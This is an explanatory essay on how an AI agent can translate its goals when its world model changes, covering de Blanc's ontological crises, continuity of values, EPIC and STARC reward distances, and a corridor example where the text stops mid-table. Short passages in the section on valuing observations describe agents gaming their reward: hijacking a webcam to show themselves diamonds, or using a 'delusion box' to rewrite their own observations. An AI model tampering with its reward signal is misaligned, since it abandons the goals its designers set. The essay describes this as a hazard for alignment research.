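# What it would mean for values to change continuously when a world model changes

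## World models, utility functions and the translation between them

An agent that plans needs a model of how the world responds to its actions and a ranking of the outcomes that the model allows. The model can change while the ranking stays the same. If the ranking refers to things that only the old model contains, the agent can no longer apply its goals. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean the agent's model of its environment. He wrote about artificial agents, but he noted that people go through such crises too. For example, someone may learn that the world consists of atoms and then wonder what room that leaves for love or free will.

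The agent needs a way to restate its old goals in terms of the new model, and someone has to judge whether the restatement is good. One proposed test is continuity, which requires that a small change in the model produce only a small change in values.

### Models and utilities

A world model is a set of possible states with rules for how actions change them and what the agent then observes. De Blanc works with finite models. At each time step, the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, which in turn determines the probabilities of each observation. The agent sees only the observations. Computer scientists call this a partially observable Markov decision process. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) illustrates it with a grid in which two cells give the same reading because the agent cannot locate itself precisely. An agent in either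 cell can only assign a probability to being in each.

Suppose a room can be cold or warm, and an agent can either heat it or wait. The world model consists entirely of the following probabilities. Heating turns a cold room warm with probability 0.9 and keeps a warm room warm. Waiting lets a warm room go cold with probability 0.3 and leaves a cold room cold. A lamp lights with probability 0.95 when the room is warm and 0.05 when it is cold.

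A utility function assigns a number to each state of a model, with higher numbers for states the agent prefers. If the agent likes warmth, we could set U(warm) = 1 and U(cold) = 0. When the agent is unsure of the state, it averages the utilities of the possible states, weighted by their probabilities, so a room that is warm with probability 0.8 has an expected utility of 0.8.

### The temperature example

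De Blanc imagines an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Its programmers can specify this goal easily, because the classical model contains atoms and temperature depends on how they move. Then the agent adopts a quantum model. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in quantum physics, and the new model may not refer to them at all, which would leave the utility function without an input. Physicists do assign temperatures to quantum systems, so a sensible translation exists, but the agent still needs a procedure for finding it.

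Keeping the old utility function when the world model changes can alter what an agent does. The LessWrong article *ontology identification* considers an agent built to make as much diamond as possible, whose utility function counts carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Its programmers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics. Ideally, the agent would discover nuclei and start counting those with six protons. But suppose the utility function returns the same constant for every universe made of quarks. The agent's actions in those universes can't affect its utility, so it behaves exactly as if it gave them probability zero. Its choices then depend only on the few unlikely hypotheses in which carbon is still fundamental, such as a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. This is a thought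 experiment about an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, and nobody has observed the behaviour. However, the equivalence between constant utility and zero probability follows from arithmetic and holds for any agent that maximises expected utility.

### Valuing observations alone

A utility function defined only on sequences of observations never needs translating, because observations arrive in the same format whatever the agent believes about their causes. For example, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical idealisation of a general agent, weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and maximises the numbers that arrive in a reward channel.

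De Blanc rejects this solution. He argues that people build agents to change the environment, and that a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. The agent may learn to manipulate the signal instead. For example, an agent that values pictures of diamonds can take over its own webcam and show itself pictures of diamonds.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives a more formal version of the worry, taken from Ring and Orseau. They imagine a delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists. If it exists, using it brings the maximum reward of 1, so using it is worth at least P. Let r be the average reward, below 1, that the agent can earn without the box. Refusing the box is then worth at most rP + (1 − P). If r is 0.8, using the box is the better choice once P exceeds 5/6, and an agent that explores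 can push P as close to 1 as it likes. Hibbard warns that their arguments are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau also found that an agent that seeks knowledge instead of reward does not consistently choose the box.

Hibbard's own remedy is to define utility on the model. His dogs are out of sight as he writes, but he believes that they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are and not about what he currently sees. Formally, the agent infers a model q from its history h of actions and observations, and computes

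u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z),

where z runs over the possible histories of the model's hidden states. The result is still a number attached to a history of interactions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to a very wide class of utility functions on such histories, well beyond sums of rewards. But in Hibbard's formula the number depends on q, and a different model has different hidden states. The translation problem is back. Hibbard hopes to handle it with specifications (descriptions or images of a person, for instance) that the agent matches to structures in whatever model it learns, and he concedes that a specification may fail to match anything.

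An agent has to translate its goals if they concern the world behind its observations. It can avoid translation by caring only about the observations, but then it cares about the wrong thing.

### Translation by composition

De Blanc's method uses a translation map, a rule that sends each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to a probability distribution over old states. The direction matters. The agent needs a utility for every new state, so it starts from the new state, finds what that state corresponds to in the old model, and looks up the old utility there. If φ is the map and U the old utility function, the translated utility is the composition U ∘ φ. Where φ gives a distribution, the agent averages:

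U′(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U(t), summing over the old states t.

Suppose the agent in the room finds that it had overlooked an intermediate condition. Its new model has three states, cold, mild and warm. The map sends cold and warm to the old states with the same names, and mild to an even mixture of the two.

| New state | Weight on old "cold" | Weight on old "warm" | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|---|
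| cold | 1 | 0 | 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 |
| mild | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| warm | 0 | 1 | 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 |

The 0.5 for mild is calculated like an expected utility, but the weights represent resemblance rather than uncertainty. The agent knows that the room is mild, and the mixture expresses that mild resembles cold and warm equally. Averaging over resemblances as if they were uncertainties is a convenient choice, but it means that a newly discovered state can never have a higher utility than the best old state or a lower one than the worst, because an average always lies within the range of the numbers that go into it.

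Mixtures are still useful. Suppose an old model has ten positions on a line, with utilities from 0 to 9, and a new model divides the same line into a hundred positions. If each block of ten new positions maps to a single old one, the translated utility is flat within each block and jumps by 1 at the next. A map that shifts its weight gradually from one old position to the next makes the utility rise gradually instead.

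The translated utilities therefore depend on φ. If φ had mapped mild entirely to warm, the translated utility of mild would have been 1, and the agent would have had no reason to heat a mild room further. De Blanc chooses the φ that makes each model simulate the other as well as possible. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses a stricter definition, in which a linear ontology translation is a linear function that turns one model's description of a thing, given as a list of feature values, into exactly the other model's description of the same thing. De Blanc's φ is also linear, since it is a table of weights, but he only requires the best approximate fit, which seems right when the old model was wrong.

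Some choices of φ require value judgments. A carbon-14 atom has six protons, like ordinary carbon, but two more neutrons. The old diamond-counting function did not distinguish the two because the atomic model had no neutrons in it, and the new physics does not determine whether carbon-14 should count.

### Models that match, and models that nearly match

Translation is easiest between two models that differ only in the names of their states. A relabelling changes the names of a model's states but leaves its dynamics and observations unchanged, as when the room's states are called A and B instead of cold and warm. An isomorphism is a one-to-one matching between the states of two models that preserves dynamics and observations, such as matching A with cold and B with warm.

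*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) studies agents that have to cooperate after training separately, and its isomorphisms match agents, actions and observations as well as states. In its example, two players score a point if they pull levers with the same number and lose one otherwise. If the numbers on the second player's levers are swapped, the players must pull different numbers to score, but the structure of the game is unchanged. De Blanc, by contrast, treats actions and observations as fixed by the agent's body, so only states can be renamed. This restriction hides some resemblances that appear only when actions can be renamed too. Joosten and Küfer (2022), in *Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a method that keeps the names of moves fixed will miss the rotations of a tic-tac-toe board.

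An automorphism is an isomorphism from a model to itself, or a symmetry of the model. If a coin lies under a cup that the agent can never lift, swapping heads and tails changes none of the model's predictions. The agent may still prefer heads, but the model's structure gives no basis for deciding which of the new model's two coin states should inherit that preference.

Measuring how closely two models match requires a distance, which assigns a number to each pair of things. Mathematicians usually require a distance to be symmetric, to obey the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), and to be zero only between a thing and itself. A pseudometric drops the last requirement, so it can be zero between different things. For example, the difference in age between two people is a pseudometric, since two people born on the same day are at distance zero. A pseudometric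 is often what one wants for world models, because two relabelled copies of the same model ought to be at distance zero.

A topology specifies which points count as arbitrarily close to which, and continuity depends only on the topology. Measuring in miles instead of kilometres changes every distance but not the topology. Wyeth and Hutter use a topology on infinite histories in which two histories are close if they agree for a long time from the start. Suppose an agent gets utility 1 − 1/n for first pressing a button at step n, and 0 for never pressing it. Histories with later and later presses come arbitrarily close to the history with no press, but their utilities approach 1, not 0, so the utility function is discontinuous at that history. The agent has no best plan, because pressing one step later is always better but never pressing gives 0. Wyeth and Hutter require their generalised agent's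 utility function to be continuous, and prove that the agent then has an optimal policy.

World models make probabilistic predictions, so comparing them usually means comparing probability distributions. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If one forecaster gives rain 70% and another gives it 60%, the distance is 0.1.

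The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the expected log-ratio of a true distribution p to an approximating one q. *A Note on the Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Discretized Empirical Distributions* (2026) gives the formula as

D(p‖q) = Σ p_k log(p_k / q_k),

with natural logarithms. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) lists its basic properties: it is never negative, it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and it is infinite if q rules out something that p allows. It is also not symmetric, and *Trivergence of Probability Distributions, at glance* (2015) adds that it breaks the triangle inequality. Going from a fair coin to one that lands heads 10% of the time costs 0.51, but going by way of a 25% coin costs 0.14 and then 0.09, which is less than half as much in total.

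Whether a change counts as small can depend on which of these measures is used. Suppose a burst pipe has a probability of 1% under p and zero under q. The total variation distance and D(q‖p) are then both about 0.01, but D(p‖q) is infinite. If the probability under p falls to one in a million, the first two fall to about one in a million as well, while D(p‖q) stays infinite.

If the agent merely revised the heater's success rate from 0.90 to 0.89, the old and new models would have the same states, and we could compare them by subtracting one table of probabilities from the other. Adding the mild state turns each two-by-two transition table into a three-by-three one, so the entries no longer match up. The same problem arises for the utility functions, since one assigns numbers to two states and the other to three. We still need to define what it would mean for a small change of model to give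 a small change of values when the models have different states.

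## What continuity of values requires

Suppose a rule V assigns a utility function V(M) to every world model M. We can get such a rule by fixing the agent's original model and goals and letting V(M) be the translated utility on M. De Blanc asks for something close to continuity, since he wants the translation map between two nearly isomorphic models to be nearly an isomorphism, but he leaves "nearly" undefined. A precise condition needs a distance d between models and a distance Δ between utility functions. The rule V is continuous at M if

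for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for every model N, d(M, N) < δ implies Δ(V(M), V(N)) < ε.

Here ε is the largest change in values we will tolerate. However small a positive ε we choose, the agent's values under every model close enough to M must be within ε of its values under M. The rule is continuous if this holds at every M.

Suppose models of the room differ only in the heater's success rate, and the distance between models with rates p and q is |p − q|. A rule that always gives cold utility 0, and gives warmth utility 1 when the success rate is at least 0.9 and −1 otherwise, is discontinuous at 0.9. An agent following this rule would go from wanting a warm room to wanting a cold one if it revised the success rate from 0.90 to 0.89.

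Plain continuity lets δ depend on M. Uniform continuity requires a single δ that works for every model. Suppose a rule gives warmth utility 1/p, which is the average number of attempts it takes to heat a cold room. This rule is continuous but not uniformly continuous: moving p from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the utility by about 0.04, while moving it from 0.02 to 0.01 changes it from 50 to 100. The Lipschitz condition is stronger still. It requires a constant K such that

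Δ(V(M), V(N)) ≤ K · d(M, N) for all M and N.

A utility of √p for warmth satisfies the uniform condition but not the Lipschitz one, because the slope of √p grows without limit as p approaches zero.

The stronger forms of continuity matter in practice because, with plain continuity, the size of a harmless error may depend on the true model, which nobody knows. A designer can use a Lipschitz constant to bound in advance how much a given error can change the values, and how much change can accumulate over many revisions. The constant depends on the choice of distance, not only on the topology. If we measured the distance between heaters by √|p − q|, the topology would stay the same, but the √p rule would become Lipschitz with K = 1.

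### Comparing utilities on different states

The definition doesn't specify how to measure the distance between models or between utility functions. We could compare models by their predictions, by bisimulation or by their internal structure, and later sections cover each of these. *Values Form a Shifting Landscape (and why you might care)* describes value systems as points in a space where similar ones lie closer together, but doesn't define the distance between them. If two utility functions share a set of states, we can define their distance as the largest difference between the utilities they assign to the same state. If their sets of states differ, there are at least three options.

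In the earlier room example, with its newly discovered mild state, the room starts cold and the agent acts once. In the old model, heating makes the room warm with probability 0.9. In the new model, heating leaves it cold with probability 0.1, makes it mild with probability 0.2 and makes it warm with probability 0.7. Waiting leaves it cold in both models. The translated utilities of cold, mild and warm are 0, 0.5 and 1.

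| What we compare | Old model | New model | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities of matched states (mild matched with old "warm") | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected utility of heating | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Ranking of policies | heat above wait | heat above wait | 0 |

Matching states is the most direct way to compare values, but the result depends on the matching. If we match states using the translation map's weights, the distance between the old and translated utilities is always zero, because the translated utility is by definition the old utility carried through that map. If we pick whichever matching makes the utilities agree best, an agent that loves warmth and one that loves cold count as having identical values, since we can match one agent's warm states with the other's cold states. A useful matching has to be based on something other than the translation map or the utilities, such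 as the dynamics of the two models.

Comparing policies avoids matching. A policy is a rule that picks an action from what the agent has done and observed so far. If the two models have the same actions and observations, the agent can follow the same policy in both, and we can take the largest difference between any policy's expected utilities in the two models. But this number also reflects changes in the facts. If the heater's success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the expected utility of heating falls by 0.1 even though the agent values warmth as before.

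Comparing agents by how they rank policies removes differences of scale, so an agent that gives warmth utility 1 and one that gives it utility 100 count as having the same values. The ranking still mixes facts with values, because an agent that learns its heater is a cooler will rank waiting above turning it on without caring any less about warmth. We should also compare the whole ranking, not just its top. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) gives an example in which a user prefers A to B to C, while the agent has learned to prefer A to C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, until A becomes unreachable. Then it goes to C, the user's least favourite state.

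### EPIC and STARC

Reinforcement learning researchers have worked out how to compare goals while ignoring differences that don't matter. They usually express a goal as a reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives a number for each step from state s to state s′ by action a. The agent maximises the expected sum of rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t for some discount γ between 0 and 1.

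Many different reward functions express the same goal. Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change which policy is better, and neither does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where Φ can be any function on states. In the discounted sum over a history, the amount added for arriving at a state cancels the amount subtracted for leaving it. If Φ is bounded, the infinite sum leaves only −Φ(s₀), and no policy can affect the starting state s₀.

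Gleave and colleagues' distance, called EPIC, first replaces each reward function by a standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The expectation is over states S and S′ and an action A, drawn independently from distributions that the user fixes in advance. Any shaping terms cancel in this expression. EPIC then measures the correlation r between the two standard versions over a chosen distribution of steps, and the distance is √((1 − r)/2). It is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, which is the reward an agent loses under one function when it optimises the other. Their bound holds when the chosen distribution covers the steps the agent will take.

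Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, tighten this. Their recipe has three steps:

- Standardise the reward function so that shaping disappears, along with any shifting of reward between the possible results of an action that leaves the action's average reward unchanged.
- Divide by the size of the result, so that scale disappears. One suitable size is the gap between the best and the worst policy's expected reward.
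- Measure the ordinary distance between the two results.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies alike. It gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret, measured as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC gives no such lower bound, and it can be positive for two reward functions that rank all policies alike. In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC distance that used the same type of norm.

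Skalse and colleagues also prove that any two distances with both regret bounds agree up to constant factors. The two distances therefore give the same topology, and the same rules are Lipschitz under both, though the constant K may differ. For reward functions in a fixed environment, this nearly settles how to measure a change in values.

But the environment has to stay fixed. Gleave and colleagues point out that no reward distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment, because if an environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, all policies are equally good and regret is always zero. STARC gets its lower bound by using the environment's dynamics. Both methods also require the two reward functions to share their states and actions. When an agent changes its world model, the states and dynamics change.

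We can still borrow the idea by shifting and scaling the expected utilities of the shared policies in each model so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. The distance is then the largest remaining difference between the two models on any shared policy. In the room example, heating gets 1 and waiting gets 0 in both models, so the distance is zero. This distance does not separate facts from values, and it is undefined if all the shared policies are equally good in either model.

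### Three facts about the condition

**If every model is isolated, every rule is continuous.** A model M is isolated if, for some δ > 0, no other model lies within δ of M. If we use this δ in the definition, we only have to check N = M, and Δ(V(M), V(M)) = 0 is below any ε. So the condition holds for every rule, including one that picks utilities at random. A discrete topology is one in which every point is isolated.

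If we set the distance between any two different models to 1, every model is isolated, so any rule for assigning values to models is continuous. The same is true of any finite list of models at positive distances from each other, though a Lipschitz condition with a particular K would still constrain the rule. If a distance always puts models with different numbers of states at least 1 apart, continuity places no restriction on what happens when the agent discovers a new state, the case we most wanted it to cover. The same problem arises for values in *Final Topology for Preference Spaces* (Schenone, 2020). In its topology for strict preferences, which never leave two options tied, each preference is isolated, so it makes no sense to ask what a slight change of preference would do.

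**A continuous rule gives the same values to models at distance zero.** If d(M, N) = 0, then d(M, N) is below every δ, so Δ(V(M), V(N)) is below every ε and must be zero. If Δ ignores scale, "the same values" means the same up to scale. The choice of distance between models therefore determines which differences between them can never affect the values under a continuous rule. If all models were at distance zero from each other, only a rule that never changed the agent's values would be continuous.

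**For a bounded utility, the translated utility changes by at most its range times the total variation change in the translation map.** Let φ and ψ be two translation maps, and write φ(t) and ψ(t) for the weights that they give to the old state t, starting from some new state s. Let m be the lowest old utility and R the range, that is, the highest minus the lowest. The two translated utilities of s differ by

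Σ φ(t)U(t) − Σ ψ(t)U(t) = Σ (φ(t) − ψ(t)) · (U(t) − m).

Subtracting m does not change the sum, because the weights of each map add up to 1. Dropping every term in which φ(t) is less than ψ(t) can only increase the sum, because those terms are negative or zero. In the remaining terms, U(t) − m is at most R, and the differences φ(t) − ψ(t) add up to the total variation distance between φ and ψ, so the whole sum is at most R times that distance. Swapping φ and ψ gives the same bound in the other direction.

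For example, suppose that the map for the mild state changes from an even mixture to 40% cold and 60% warm. The total variation distance is 0.1 and the range of utilities is 1, so the utility of mild can change by at most 0.1. It rises by that much, from 0.5 to 0.6. The old utilities must be bounded, because if the map moves a weight of 1/n to an old state with utility n², the change in the map shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the change in utility is about n. *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses a similar product of a reward bound and a total variation distance to limit how far apart the same state can be in two processes with the same states and actions.

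So for bounded utilities, composing the old utility with a translation map can't cause a jump. If a small change of model makes the translated utility jump, the choice of map must have jumped.

### Continuous values, discontinuous choices

Even a continuous rule can lead to sudden changes in behaviour. Suppose an agent has two options with utilities 1 and 1 + x, where x is a small number that depends on the model. If x changes from 0.001 to −0.001, the best choice switches from the second option to the first, but the best attainable utility only falls from 1.001 to 1.

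Claude Berge's maximum theorem covers the general case. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states it as follows. Let f(x, θ) be the value of option x when a parameter is θ, and let C(θ) be the set of available options. Suppose that f is continuous, and that C(θ) varies continuously with θ and is always non-empty and compact (for a set of points in ordinary space, compact means closed and bounded). Then the best attainable value

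f*(θ) = max f(x, θ), over x in C(θ),

is continuous in θ. The set of best options is non-empty and compact, and it is also upper hemicontinuous. This means that if an open set contains all the best options at θ, it also contains all the best options at every parameter close enough to θ. Moving slightly away from θ can eliminate some of the best options, but it can't bring in a new one from far away. At x = 0 both options in the example are best, and on either side one of them drops out. *Berge's Maximum Theorem for Noncompact Image Sets* (2013) extends the theorem to some sets of options that are not compact.

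In our case the parameter is the world model and the options are policies. Suppose that no policy's expected utility differs by more than ε between models M and N. Let p be the best policy in M and q the best policy in N. The expected utility of q in M is at most ε below its expected utility in N. In N, q does at least as well as p, and p's expected utility there is at most ε below its expected utility in M. So an agent that chooses with N when M is correct loses at most 2ε by its own standards, even though its behaviour may look completely different.

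It seems right to require continuity of an agent's values rather than its choices. When an agent has to pick one of two separate options, its choices can't be continuous unless it always picks the same one or randomises between them. Still, the agent's near-indifference at the point where its choice switches may not comfort other people. If it is almost indifferent between flooding a valley and leaving it dry, a small modelling error could decide which it does, and the people who live there have good reason to care about the result.

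### Nearly constant utilities

An agent's preferences can also reverse when its utilities barely change. Suppose a new model resembles the old one so little that the translation map spreads its weight almost evenly. New state a maps to old "warm" with weight 0.501, and new state b with weight 0.499. The agent prefers a. If a small revision of the model swaps these weights, each utility changes by only 0.002, but the agent now prefers b. Since multiplying all utilities by a positive constant does not change which policy is best, an agent with no other goals would pursue b as single-mindedly as it had pursued a.

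The problem arises near total indifference, where every state has the same utility. Skalse and colleagues note that a tiny reward function and its negative can be arbitrarily close together, yet rank policies in opposite orders. Their distance therefore treats opposite rewards as far apart, however small they are. This captures the agent's goals more accurately, but it makes any rule that passes smoothly through zero discontinuous.

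Schenone looks for a topology on preferences in which a function of preferences is continuous exactly when the matching function of utilities is. Dividing any utility function by 2, then by 3, and so on leaves the preferences unchanged, but the utilities approach the constant zero, which represents total indifference. Total indifference therefore has to count as arbitrarily close to every preference, and the only topology that meets his requirement is the trivial one, which does not separate any preference from any other. If he excludes total indifference, the topology becomes less trivial, but some different preferences still have no separate neighbourhoods, because an agent can favour one option by an ever smaller margin until the two are tied.

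Social choice theorists run into a related difficulty when they combine the preferences of several people. *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (2026) describes Graciela Chichilnisky's 1980 impossibility theorem for methods that are continuous, treat everyone alike and respect unanimity. Later work showed that such a method essentially requires the space of preferences to be contractible, meaning that we can shrink it continuously to a point. With three outcomes, fixing the zero and the scale of the utilities leaves a circle of possible preferences around the point of total indifference, and a circle is not contractible. An agent would face this obstacle if it found two equally good translations of its goals and wanted to combine the two rankings without favouring either. It could average the utilities continuously, but two opposite utility functions average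 to a constant, where the ranking jumps.

We could require translated utilities to stay some minimum distance from constant. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests a similar restriction for reward functions that an observer infers from behaviour. We could also give the agent something else to care about on a fixed scale, such as energy. If the energy used for heating is worth 0.01 to the agent and its remaining preference for warmth is worth 0.002, it will stop heating, and reversing that preference won't make it do anything drastic.

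### The case for continuity

Every model that an agent learns from data contains errors. If an estimate of 0.89 instead of 0.90 can turn a goal into its opposite, nobody can trust the agent's goals, even if the translation would have been perfect with the exact model. Continuity prevents such reversals, at least when the errors are small enough. We can also test for continuity without knowing the correct translation, by comparing the values that the rule assigns to neighbouring models.

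Inverse reinforcement learning is a real example of a rule that fails the continuity requirement. It infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, using a model of what their actions do. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers an observer whose model is slightly wrong. Under all three standard assumptions about how behaviour reflects goals, even an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to an error of 0.5 in the inferred reward, on a STARC scale where 1 is the maximum. At 0.5, the two rewards are nearly unrelated.

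The room example shows why. Suppose someone gets a reward of 1 million when heating succeeds and −9 million when it fails. If heating succeeds 90% of the time, these rewards average to zero, so they don't affect the person's behaviour and an observer can't detect them. If the success rate is really 89%, they average to −100,000, which could outweigh everything else the person cares about. This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't estimate how often such rewards occur, but it shows that a reasonable-looking method can fail the test badly.

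Continuity can rule out erratic translations, but passing the test is weak evidence that a translation is good. A rule that makes the agent indifferent to everything is continuous, and so is one that always makes it hate what it used to love.

### The case against

A more serious objection is that some small changes to a world model should change values a lot. Suppose an agent runs a machine that does useful work worth 1, then adopts a model in which the machine is conscious and suffers, which makes running it worth −99. The two models predict almost the same observations, and differ by 0.001 in the probability of one reading on one scan. If we measure the distance between models by their predictions, a Lipschitz rule would need a constant of at least 100,000 to allow the change, and such a constant would hardly restrict anything else. If the models make exactly the same predictions, a continuous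 rule has to value the machine identically in both, which an agent that cares about suffering should not do.

Agents rarely switch from one model to another all at once. If the agent gives probability p to the model in which the machine suffers, the expected utility of running it is 1 − 100p. This falls smoothly as p rises, and the agent turns the machine off once p exceeds 0.01. So its values can differ sharply between models while its expected utilities change gradually with the evidence. I think this resolves much of the worry about sudden changes, but it requires utilities that are comparable across models and doesn't address measurement errors within a single model.

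Another answer is to measure the distance between models differently. If consciousness matters so much, perhaps two models that differ about it are far apart, even if they make the same predictions. A distance that gives more weight to differences in the things the agent values would allow a large change of values here and still rule one out when the heater's success rate changes by 0.01.

There is a risk of circularity, because we seem to need the translated values already to know which differences matter in the new model. In the extreme case, we could define d(M, N) as Δ(V(M), V(N)), and then every rule V would be Lipschitz with K = 1, however bad it was. Economists who study how to rank outcomes across generations face a similar choice. Some rankings that satisfy basic ethical requirements can't be continuous in the usual topologies, and *Intergenerational Preferences and Continuity* (2024)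 instead finds the smallest topology in which a given ranking is continuous. That topology is reasonable to want to know, but it can't be evidence that the ranking is good, because it was built to fit the ranking.

We can avoid the circle by fixing the weights before choosing a translation. The distance could give extra weight to whatever the old utility function depends on, such as temperature. This works for things the old model already contained, but not for neutrons or consciousness if the agent had never heard of them. Someone could instead decide in advance that a difference about whether anything suffers counts as large. The condition would then have real content, because a translation could still fail it elsewhere. But the judgement that suffering matters would come from whoever set the weights, and continuity would only check that the translation does not respond strongly to differences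 this person considered small.

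## De Blanc's translation rule and its continuity condition

Composing a bounded utility function with a translation map can't create a jump, so continuity depends on how the agent picks the map. De Blanc sets three requirements for it:

1. The map depends only on the structure of the two models, and the labels of their states make no difference.
2. If the models are isomorphic, the map is an isomorphism.
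3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, the map is nearly an isomorphism.

The labelling requirement is there because the names of hidden states are arbitrary. Zubia and Jansen (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification*, study models in which unobserved states produce observations and nobody acts. Renaming the states leaves the probability of every sequence of observations unchanged, so data cannot distinguish one naming from another. Researchers who study whether data determine a single model therefore often require uniqueness only up to renaming. A rule that used the names would make an agent's values depend on an arbitrary choice of names.

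De Blanc admits that the isomorphism requirement may look irrelevant, because an agent gains nothing by switching to a model with the same structure. He includes it mainly as a special case of the near-isomorphism requirement, which is the one that matters in practice. He argues that because both models describe the same reality, each should resemble it, and so they should resemble each other.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because an old model can predict well and still have a structure quite unlike the world's. For example, the two-state model of the room predicts the lamp well, but a real room has vastly more than two states. Two models that both predict well should make similar predictions, but their states need not nearly match one to one.

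The near-isomorphism requirement is close to a continuity condition, but de Blanc never defines "nearly". *What's a good ontology?* (2015), a blog post, turns the requirement into a claim about values, that small changes of ontology should give near-isomorphisms between utility functions. The post does not specify which changes to a model's variables are harmless. Its claim differs in an important way from de Blanc's own wording, which concerns the map between states.

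### The rule step by step

De Blanc writes each model as a set of tables. For each action x, the table T₀ˣ holds the old model's transition probabilities, with a column for each current state and a row for each next state. A₀ holds the old model's observation probabilities, with a column for each state and a row for each possible reading. T₁ˣ and A₁ are the corresponding tables for the new model. The map φ is also a table, and each of its columns gives one new state's weights on the old states.

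He then adds a map in the other direction, from old states to new ones, and calls it φ⁻¹. The name is fanciful, as he says himself, because φ⁻¹ need not undo φ. With both maps, the agent can use the old model to predict what an action does in the new one:

- Start from a new state and use φ to translate it into old states.
- Use T₀ˣ to predict the effect of the action in the old model.
- Use φ⁻¹ to translate the prediction back into new states.

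In matrix notation, read from right to left, the result is φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, which should be close to T₁ˣ, the new model's own prediction. The new model should simulate the old one in the same way, so φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. Computer scientists call this kind of mutual simulation bisimulation, and a later section covers distances based on it.

Both models use the same readings, so readings don't need to be translated back. A₀φ, the reading that the old model predicts after a new state is translated into an old one, should therefore be close to A₁, the new model's own prediction. Likewise, A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀.

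De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. He compares two tables column by column and adds up the divergences, treating each model's own table as the truth and the translated table as the approximation. The agent chooses φ and φ⁻¹ together to minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The formula printed in his paper has φ⁻¹A₀φ where this one has A₀φ, and φA₁φ⁻¹ where this one has A₁φ⁻¹. The printed products are usually undefined, because A₀φ produces a list of probabilities for readings, while φ⁻¹ applies only to a list of weights on old states. His example has three readings and four old states, so the dimensions don't match. The text just before his formula describes A₀φ and A₁φ⁻¹, whose dimensions do match.

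The lowest score that any pair of maps achieves could serve as the missing measure of "nearly", though de Blanc doesn't propose this. It is zero for isomorphic models, but it can also be zero for others. Suppose the old model has one state, and the new model splits it into two that give the same readings, with the agent equally likely to be in either after each step. Mapping both new states to the old one, and the old one to each new state with equal probability, gives a score of zero. If the agent instead never leaves the new state it starts in, the old model can't predict which state that is, and the score is positive.

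A more serious problem is that the score can be infinite, as the divergence was for the burst pipe in the first section. If a lamp has zero probability of flickering in every state of the old model, then flickering also has zero probability in every column of A₀φ, because each column is a mixture of columns of A₀. Once the new model gives flickering any positive probability, the score is infinite for every map and can't be used to choose between them. A tiny revision of the model can therefore leave the agent without a translation. A new transition causes less trouble, because blurring φ⁻¹ slightly lets the old model give every new state some probability. We could repair the rule by giving every reading a small positive probability in each prediction, or by replacing the divergence with total variation distance, which never exceeds 1.

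*Aggregated Wasserstein Metric and State Registration for Hidden Markov Models* (2017) describes a later method similar to φ. It matches the states of two models by what they emit, using optimal transport, which looks for the way to move one distribution's weight onto another with the least total movement. When the models differ only in their labels, the method finds the renaming. When their states don't match one to one, it gives a soft matching, as φ does. Emissions alone would not be enough to match the states in de Blanc's example, where several states give the same reading and only their positions distinguish them.

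### Four cells become five

De Blanc's agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move one cell left or right, and stays put if it walks into a wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end, so the old utilities, from left to right, are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc expects that the agent should now stand at the right end of the longer corridor. He allows, as a stretch, that it might stand one step short of the end, because the corridor is longer than it thought.

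He looked for the best maps by hill climbing, a method that starts from random numbers and keeps making small changes that improve the score. Ten runs ended in several different local optima, where no small change helps. His best run gave this φ:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
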